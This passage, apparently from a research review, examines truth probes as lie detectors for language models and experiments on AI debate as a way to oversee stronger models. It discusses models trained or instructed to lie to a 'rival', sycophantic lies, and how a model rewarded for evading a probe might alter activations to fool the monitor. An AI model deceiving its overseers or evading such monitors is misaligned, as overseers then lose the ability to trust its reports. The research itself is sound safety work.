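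The post tested this too, by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. For UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% on the second round and had dropped only slightly after 20 rounds. The researcher answered that they had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that the 20 probes might all sort statements in much the same way. If so, any of them could be used to answer questions. Someone who wants to know which direction carries the model's beliefs would still need other evidence.

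### Statements with "not" in them

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested supervised probes and CCS on negated statements. Their supervised probes were small neural networks trained on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B. A probe trained on other topics, such as animals and cities, classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly at the model's last layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it scored 40.8%, worse than guessing. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%.

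They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data, perhaps "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". The first result supports this well. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because negated statements made up only about 3% of the new training set, and a probe could ignore them and still fit the rest almost perfectly.

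CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, whether or not they were true, because it had learned to detect the word "not". The CCS formula allows this, since a probe that always answers 1 for the affirmative version and 0 for the negated one has a loss of zero. Subtracting the averages should have prevented the probe from learning this, but it did not.

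More recent results depend on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on simple statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers they ranked negated statements correctly too. So probes don't always fail on negation, though depth alone can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from late layers of an older model. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that take several steps to judge, such as arithmetic.

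### Transfer to other kinds of truth

Negation is one case of a more general test, in which researchers train a probe on one dataset and score it on another. CCS originally did well on this test. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately.

Probes have transferred less well between other datasets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model goes along with the user. They also missed lies in a setting that inverted the usual expectation of honesty, and a probe trained on that setting had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. Training on all the datasets together gave high scores on each of them, which shows that a single direction can separate true from false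 in all of them but doesn't test whether a probe works on a kind of lie it wasn't trained on.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes on datasets left out of their training. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets. Training probes on several datasets together improved transfer to the one left out for all five instruction-tuned models, by 23 to 42 percentage points in the examples given. Older GPT-2 models gained at most 5.2 points. Much of the poor transfer in the newer models therefore came from training the probes on too narrow a dataset.

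The examples used to train a lie detector may not resemble the lies people most want to catch. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that detectors that worked on models told to lie did much worse on 13 models trained to lie. A language model that read those models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this was partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

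A lower score on new data can also mean that the data contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a *floor*, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a *ceiling*, the best possible from the whole input. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, for which both limits have exact values. On unfamiliar data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before and 82% after. Someone using only the raw scores would have wrongly attributed the drop to the model's representation. But this defence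 doesn't help with simple negated facts, because adding "not" to a sentence leaves its truth just as clear.

### Does the probe know more than the model says?

If a probe is more accurate than the model's own answers, this might suggest that the model encodes information that its answers don't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of probes and answers in two models on three datasets. The probes were always more accurate, but by widely varying amounts. For the model GPT-J, the difference was 0.7 points on a set of general yes-or-no questions and 20.6 points on a collection of factual claims.

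In many cases the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions rather than a larger share of confident right answers. Suppose a model answers some questions with 90% confidence but is right only half the time. A probe that is 55% confident on those questions and right 55% of the time is more accurate and much better calibrated, but it has uncovered almost no hidden knowledge. Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. These were common only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many mistakes.

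The comparison also favoured the probes, because they trained on labelled answers while the model answered without any examples. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model, GPT-2 XL, on correct answers too, it scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, argues that a flaw in a truth probe's training data can produce AUCs well below 0.5 on deceptive models. Some researchers have reported such scores, which might also suggest that the models had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Jayabahu's experiments use a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival.

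| Who asks | True bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Researchers often train truth probes on examples where the model is expected to be honest, which here means the ally trials. On those trials the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe learns to read. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for them must add up to one, and an AUC of 0 for the true bit means an AUC of 1 for the required answer.

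Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The code for the answer changed on every trial so that a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a particular letter. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials averaged an AUC of 0.006 when predicting the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations.

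The score of 0.006 is evidence that the information was still there, since reversing the probe's output would give 0.994. The mixed probe's direction ranks the true bit correctly on rival trials without that reversal. But the mixed probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have no such rival trials to train on.

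Aliasing can invert a probe's score, but it doesn't always do so. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Retraining can also create differences between probes. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B various instructions to deceive and compared a probe retrained for each instruction with one trained only once. For one instruction, both were perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the probe trained once scored 0.986. Perfect accuracy on honest examples is therefore poor evidence that a probe will track the truth when a model lies, and this weakens both favourable and unfavourable results.

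Jayabahu did not reproduce the earlier failures and doesn't claim that aliasing caused them, but does point out a parallel with negation. A statement's truth value and the truth value it would have without any "not" are the same for affirmative statements and opposite for negated ones. This fits the AUCs near 0 that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers.

A simpler possible explanation for the perfect scores is that the mixed probe just reads a copy of the secret bit, which the prompt states. To test this, Jayabahu made a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers under a rule. On a Gemma model with instructions to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This delay counts against simple copying, but the model lied on only about 55% of rival trials, and three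 attempts to train models to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed.

None of this shows that the model uses the direction the mixed probe found. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma along it, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. A very strong push did make a Qwen model answer truthfully on 57% of the rival trials where the bit was 1, but a push that favours answering "1" would do the same. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the direction from the ally-trained probe had a much larger effect on answers, even though it was worse at reading the truth. Jayabahu also deleted a truth direction, which left behaviour unchanged, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly afterwards. The deletion had not removed the information, so it can't show whether the model needed it.

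## Should a truth probe be judged by causal intervention instead?

Causal intervention tests whether a model uses the direction a probe has found, which gives truth probes an evaluation metric besides accuracy. The two metrics often give different results, so someone whose probe does badly on one can cite the other.

### Deleting a property

In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used deletion to test whether a language model needs the information a probe can read, a method they called *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, then removed the probe's direction from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing one direction is rarely enough, since others may carry the same information, so they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until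 linear probes could no longer predict the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any large deletion may do some damage. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarize the result as showing that how well a probe predicts a property need not match how much the model's task depends on it.

Deleting directions can show that a model depends on something in them, but a truth direction should have a more specific effect. Moving a false statement's activation one way along it should make the model treat the statement as true, and moving a true statement's activation the other way should make the model treat it as false.

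### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Their procedure had five steps:

1. **Find where to intervene.** They gave the model a false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to label it "TRUE", so they intervened there.
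2. **Fit a direction.** They trained probes on true and false statements about, for example, which country a city is in.
3. **Set the size of the push.** They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement.
4. **Push.** They showed the model statements about what Spanish words mean and asked for a label. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones.
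5. **Measure.** They recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

Let *D*₊ be the average of that difference for true statements, *D*₋ the average for false ones, and *D*′ the average for false ones after the push. The *normalised indirect effect* is

(*D*′ − *D*₋) / (*D*₊ − *D*₋).

If the averages are 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the push raises the false average to 0.4, the effect is 0.8. An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

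Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression and the unsupervised method CCS with a simpler *mass-mean probe*, whose direction is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. An invented example shows why the best direction for classifying may not be the best for intervening. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first number goes up by 1 if the statement is true and down by 1 if it is false. Both numbers also go up by 2 if the statement mentions a capital city, which is unrelated to its truth, and down by 2 if it doesn't. All four combinations are equally common.

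The average activation is then (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0). This direction classifies only half the statements correctly, because the first number depends more on the unrelated feature than on truth. Logistic regression can subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the unrelated feature and classifies every statement correctly. But adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activation produces exactly the activation of a true statement with the same unrelated feature. Adding the logistic direction, which the scaling rule makes (1, −1), would also change the unrelated feature.

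The real probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but their effects differed widely. The table gives the effects for three of the five sets of training data.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
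| Cities, with negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities, with negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Across the four training sets made up of true and false statements, the mass-mean probe had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Most of its advantage came from the smaller model, where its effect averaged 0.72, against 0.24 for logistic regression. On the larger model the averages were 0.83 and 0.79, so testing only that model would have given little reason to prefer the mass-mean probe.

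More accurate probes didn't always have a larger causal effect. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on statements that one number is larger than another, and then added statements that one number is smaller than another. The added data made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, at above 95%. But on the 13B model, the mass-mean probe's effect on false statements fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the logistic regression probe's fell from 0.28 to 0.07.

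The scaling rule may explain part of the mass-mean probe's lead. If *δ* is the mass-mean direction and *w* the logistic one, the logistic push under this rule is (*w·δ*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, the part of *δ* that lies along *w*. It is never longer than *δ*, and it is half as long if the two directions are 60 degrees apart. Matching the pushes by probe score is reasonable, but the comparison then varies both the direction and the size of the push. Repeating it with pushes of equal length would separate the two effects.

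The bottom two rows of the table give another reason to doubt the causal test. Those probes were trained on texts that made no factual claims and ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. The mass-mean probes were poor at classifying truth overall, and did worse than chance on some datasets, yet they had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. A push towards "likely" could therefore make the model answer "TRUE" without using a truth direction. The correlation was −0.89 in the negated Spanish statements, so repeating the intervention on those would help to distinguish truth from likelihood. Accuracy has the same problem when truth labels are perfectly aliased with another property, and switching to a causal test doesn't by itself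 solve it.

### Accurate directions with little effect

Researchers have since found directions that classify truth well but do little or nothing for a model's answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the best general truth direction classified statements with an accuracy of between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the domain. For a causal test, the researchers used repeated deletion on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to separate a general direction from directions specific to one domain. They then asked the model 1,024 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

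log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer).

Pushing along domain-specific directions raised the log odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and pushing along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These changes are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93. The domain-specific pushes also mostly strengthened answers the model already preferred and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

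The paper suggests that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. The test doesn't quite establish that, because all its questions were about facts, while the general direction came partly from data on sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one. A general direction might do better on a test that covered several kinds of truth.

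Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a starker result for Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They put falsehoods in prompts, such as a request for the population of "London, capital of France". In 25 cases the model answered as if the falsehood were true, even though a *Jacobian lens* applied to its later layers ranked the correct word among the top ten. A Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce.

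Deleting the lens's direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made the answer worse in 3. Deleting a random direction restored none. Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe on 640 prompts about other facts to distinguish prompts with false premises from prompts with true ones. The probe's accuracy was 0.77, but deleting its direction restored none of the 25 answers and changed only 3 outputs. They conclude that being able to decode a concept doesn't imply being able to control what the model says about it.

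That conclusion is right in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The probe's accuracy was 0.77 at layer 10 but only about 0.61 in layers 19 to 29, where the deletions took place, so the experiment didn't test the probe's direction where it worked best. The two deletions also do different things. Removing the direction for "France" makes it harder for the model to produce "France", which leaves room for another word. Even if the model used a direction that separates false premises from true ones, removing it would take away a sign that something was wrong, and it's hard to see why that should bring the correct answer back. Pushing the activations towards "false premise" at layer 10 would have been a fairer test.

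*Decodability is Not Causality* found a probe direction that affects a model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues told Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and used a published truth probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

The gap appeared when they broke the probe's direction *w* down into the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The obvious way to find the latents behind the probe is to rank them by the size of *w·d*, where *d* is a latent's direction. Deleting the top 16 by this measure changed only 6.1% of answers, compared with 0.8% for 16 random latents. Deleting 16 that aligned with the probe and that the model's output was also sensitive to changed 12.1%. The size of the deletion doesn't explain this larger effect, because these 16 made up only 5.7% of the activation's length,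 compared with 13.9% for the 16 ranked by alignment alone.

Alignment with the probe doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. When Tiwari and colleagues considered both, they found 16 latents whose deletion changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as deleting the whole direction. So the study is evidence against one way of interpreting a probe's weights, but it doesn't show that truth probes find directions the model doesn't use.

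### Large effects where probes do badly

The two metrics can also disagree the other way round. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 models and three datasets of true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, which a model can't know to be either. To measure causal effects, they gave a model the start of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and pushed its activations in both directions along a probe's direction. They measured how this changed the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. If Δ is the change, the effect they wanted was

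[Δ(correct, +) − Δ(correct, −)] − [Δ(random, +) − Δ(random, −)].

The second bracket removes any effect that the push has on words in general. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the absolute value of the result and divide it by the size of the random variation in their measurements. They call this the *normalised interaction effect*. Marks and Tegmark's measure is also abbreviated NIE, but the numbers aren't comparable.

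The mass-mean probe, which had the largest effects in Marks and Tegmark's tests, now had the smallest of four, at 0.155. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe had the largest, at 0.439. A version of the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues used was close behind at 0.411, even though it had classified statements poorly, especially on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Its classification score suffered partly because it had learned only "true" and "false", and the researchers added a rule for "neither" afterwards. A defender of the probe could point to that handicap and to its large effect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe its direction as causally relevant but noisy.

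The change in the mass-mean probe's ranking may come from the new test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fitted that probe at the last token of complete statements but shifted activations before the statement was complete, and they measured which word came next rather than whether the model called a statement true. The difference in position can't fully explain the change, since the probe that scored 0.411 was also fitted at the last token. Whatever the cause, the mass-mean probe finds the more causal direction only under some interventions, so anyone who replaces accuracy with causal effect still has to choose which effect to measure.

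An experiment on images is the clearest case of a strong effect with low accuracy. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision model to count up to ten black shapes. Such a model divides an image into patches and keeps an activation for each, plus one for a summary token that it uses to make its prediction. Huang and Chang took an image with one shape and replaced that shape's activation with the activation for the same shape in an image with two. When they did this in the middle layers, the model's count rose from one to two, although the image still contained one shape.

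| Activation | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does swapping it change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | About 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

Relying on probe accuracy alone would have meant overlooking the middle-layer shapes. However, the probes' poor accuracy may understate what those activations contain. The probes had 768 inputs and only about 750 training images, so a larger dataset or a non-linear probe might have found more. Swapping a whole activation also differs from pushing along a probe's direction. The swap shows that the model used something in that activation, but not that it used the information a probe would read.

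### How interventions can mislead

A model may use a direction even if intervening on it changes nothing. Suppose a model stores a statement's truth in two places, as 1 or −1 in each, and answers "true" if the sum is positive. Deleting either number alone leaves every answer the same, although the model uses both. Repeated deletion, as in amnesic probing, can remove such copies, but each round also removes more of the other information along the deleted directions. According to later work cited by Tiwari and colleagues, an intervention should remove all the information about a property and leave unrelated information alone.

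An intervention can also fail because it is made too early. The summary token in the counting model already held the count in the middle layers, but swapping the count there had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still writing the count into the token from the rest of the image and would have overwritten the swapped value. They offer this only as a preliminary interpretation. If it is right, the same information that had no effect at one layer decided the answer a few layers later.

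Pushing too hard causes the opposite mistake. Activations pushed far enough along almost any direction no longer resemble those the model normally produces, and its answers may change for reasons unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark limited each push to the normal gap between false and true statements, but they applied it at every layer in the region they had chosen. Each layer adds to what it receives from the one before, so the pushes can add up to more than that gap.

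The newer studies use several controls. Davide and Collovà deleted a random direction of equal size, which changed 7 of 25 outputs but corrected none, so counting changed outputs would have been misleading. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered only "True" or "False" and that its other next-word probabilities stayed nearly the same. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad subtracted the effect on random words. None of these controls would have detected the problem with likely text in Marks and Tegmark's data, where the intervention had a specific effect, but possibly for the wrong reason.

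In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a subtler failure of *subspace patching*, in which researchers copy only the part of an activation along one direction from one run to another. In a small example of how this can produce an illusion, the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number is 0 for every normal statement, but if it became positive, later layers would make the model answer "true". The model normally works out its answers some other way.

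Suppose we take the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 and copy the part along it from a true statement, (1, 0), to a false one, (−1, 0). The false statement's activation becomes (0, 1), and the model answers "true" because the second number is positive. As a probe, *v* is also perfectly accurate, since it gives every true statement a positive score and every false one a negative score. So *v* passes both tests even though the model never uses it to judge a normal statement.

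Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in GPT-2, a small language model, when they searched for directions that made patching work. As a check, they proposed removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and patching again. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), and copying along that direction changes nothing because the second number is 0 in both runs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in January 2024 that the definition was too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. The proposed check could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. So defenders of an intervention method answered a bad result by disputing the test, much as defenders of sparse autoencoders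 have done. Other researchers can check the second argument by training the directions differently, but the first concerns the definition and doesn't depend on the experimental results.

For truth probes, the danger depends on how researchers find the direction. A search for whatever changes the answer can select a direction that uses a normally constant number, as in the example. A mass-mean direction can't include such a number, because the number has the same average for true and false statements and cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. In the example the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), and pushing along it correctly has no effect. This is a good reason to fit a direction on labels first and test its effect afterwards, though doing so doesn't help if truth and likelihood are confounded in the labels.

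### What is the probe for?

A probe used for monitoring mainly needs to be accurate on the kinds of text it will judge, which includes raising few false alarms. It doesn't have to read anything the model uses, because a reliable by-product of lying would work just as well. A defender can therefore reasonably cite accuracy in support of a direction that has no causal effect, but only if the accuracy is good. At its best layer, the Minerva probe detected 18 of 29 errors and also flagged 4 of 20 prompts with true premises, so it would be a poor monitor regardless of the causal results. Causal evidence might still matter if developers rewarded a model during training for evading the probe, because the model could change activations it doesn't need without changing its behaviour.

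For steering, a probe's effect on the model matters far more than its accuracy. The mass-mean direction in the invented example classifies no better than chance but turns false statements into true ones perfectly. A defender of a weak classifier can fairly point to its effect, provided that it is the effect people want. In Tiwari and colleagues' deceptive model, deleting 16 latents that the model shared with the truth probe changed 90 of 800 answers but didn't make the model more honest. Of those 90 answers, 86 went from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. As with sparse autoencoders, a useful steering method should also beat simply asking the model for what one wants.

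These replies are much less convincing if the defender chooses the probe's use after seeing which score is better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* names both lie detection and intervention as possible uses before presenting any results. It is therefore fair to recommend general directions for monitoring after seeing the results, but doing so concedes that they failed the steering test.

Claims about what a model *believes* are the hardest to support, and neither probe accuracy nor causal intervention is enough. An accurate probe may detect information the model doesn't use, and an effective intervention may work through likelihood or a bias towards one answer. If a direction represents belief, the model should also use it when judging related statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs such as a premise that December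 falls in New York's winter and a hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December. The researchers shifted the premise's activation along a truth direction and checked whether the probe's score for the hypothesis changed as it should. Their results suggest that these directions play a causal part in the model's inferences.

That is better evidence of belief than a change in the next word, because intervening on one statement affected how the model treated another. But Schouten and colleagues measured the effect with a probe score, so the result doesn't show that the model would have answered differently. They also found that the probes often responded to context that should have made no difference, such as unrelated premises and premises made of random characters. Someone who believed that the days are shortest in December wouldn't become less sure after reading random characters.

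Even if a probe were coherent, we would not know whether it detects what the model judges true when it assumes the prompt is correct or what it judges true regardless of the prompt. If a prompt denies that December is in winter, a model might assume this and judge the hypothesis false, or disregard it and judge the hypothesis true. Schouten and colleagues treat both as legitimate kinds of judgement. An accuracy score would mark one of them wrong, and a causal effect on the hypothesis would not by itself show which kind the probe had found.

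## What have experiments on judge accuracy found about AI debate?

Researchers intend debate for questions that a judge can't answer alone, but they test it on questions whose answers they already know so they can score the judge. In the standard experiment, two debaters argue for a few rounds, one for the right answer to a question and the other for a wrong one. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with that of an unaided judge or with accuracy under consultancy, where a single consultant argues for one answer. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

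The judge must also need help. Many experiments create this need with QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. The debaters read the story, and the judge sees little or none of it. Other experiments hide nothing and use a judge model weaker than the debaters. Debate has done much better in the experiments that hide text from the judge.

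### From no effect to large gains

The earliest of these experiments used people in every role. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and 194 online workers to judge. The workers had 90 seconds with each story. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw extracts the writers had picked as evidence, and for the rest they saw the story, extracts and arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and extracts, so adding the arguments did not help.

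The arguments may have failed because neither writer had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

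In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), mostly experienced student debaters argued before judges who could read none of the story except the short quotations the debaters revealed. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage.

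One reason was that GPT-4 was unconvincing as a consultant when it argued for the wrong answer. It fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were more accurate when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 was also a weak debater that quoted little and often repeated itself.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a newer version of GPT-4. For each turn, GPT-4 wrote 16 arguments and another model picked the most persuasive. This time, debate helped both human and AI judges.

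| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern because it suggests that debate will keep working as AI systems become better at arguing.

However, much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested debaters who could only quote, only argue, or do both, and the AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone. This fits the earlier finding that extracts helped and arguments didn't. An opponent can still help, because a lone consultant can leave out inconvenient passages. In Michael and colleagues' study, 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies involved a judge who failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

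### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which had a hidden text. The others covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images. The debater was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Debate beat consultancy throughout. Compared with an unaided judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B on the hidden-text tasks. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better unaided. Kenton and colleagues discount the last two results because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Both explanations are plausible, but excluding those judges leaves only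 two, one of which showed no clear benefit.

The comparison with consultancy also depends on whether the consultant has to lie. In practice, an AI adviser would usually argue for the answer it believed. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately tested *open consultancy*, where the consultant argues for its own choice, and *open debate*, where one debater chooses an answer and the other has to disagree. The AI chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

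With this change, debate lost its lead. Open consultancy gave higher judge accuracy on the hidden-text tasks. On the others it did about as well as open debate for the strongest judge and better for the weaker ones. But a judge who always believes a consultant who is right 84% of the time will be right 84% of the time too, like the judge in the imagined OpenTrust procedure. When the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in open debate than in open consultancy, though they also rejected more right answers. For oversight, catching the stronger model's mistakes is probably the more important ability, and overall accuracy hides it when the model is usually right. (The metric that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed, the agent score difference, is meant to expose such a credulous judge.)

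Researchers can also strengthen a consultancy baseline by giving the judge two consultants, one for each answer, who never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) made this comparison using trained debaters. Debate beat a single consultant by 9.0 points on both easy and hard questions, but it beat the pair by only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Most of debate's apparent advantage therefore came from the judge hearing both sides rather than from the sides answering each other.

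### A critic who is allowed to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model defend its own solution instead of an assigned answer. A critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the same proposer also defended its own solution, but there was no critic. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem.

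They also changed the metric from accuracy to *macro-F1*. For verdicts of "correct", let TP be the number of right solutions the judge approves, FP the number of wrong solutions it approves, and FN the number of right solutions it rejects. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 for verdicts of "incorrect" swaps the roles of right and wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose a proposer gets 70 of 100 problems right. Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different scores:

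| Judge | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Tries to tell them apart | 50 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 70% | 0.67 |

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of correct solutions differed between settings and because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer. Those reasons would have applied whichever method had scored higher. The next table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy. Its last column shows how often the judge had checked the solution itself in the reviewed transcripts, all of which ended in a correct verdict.

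| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

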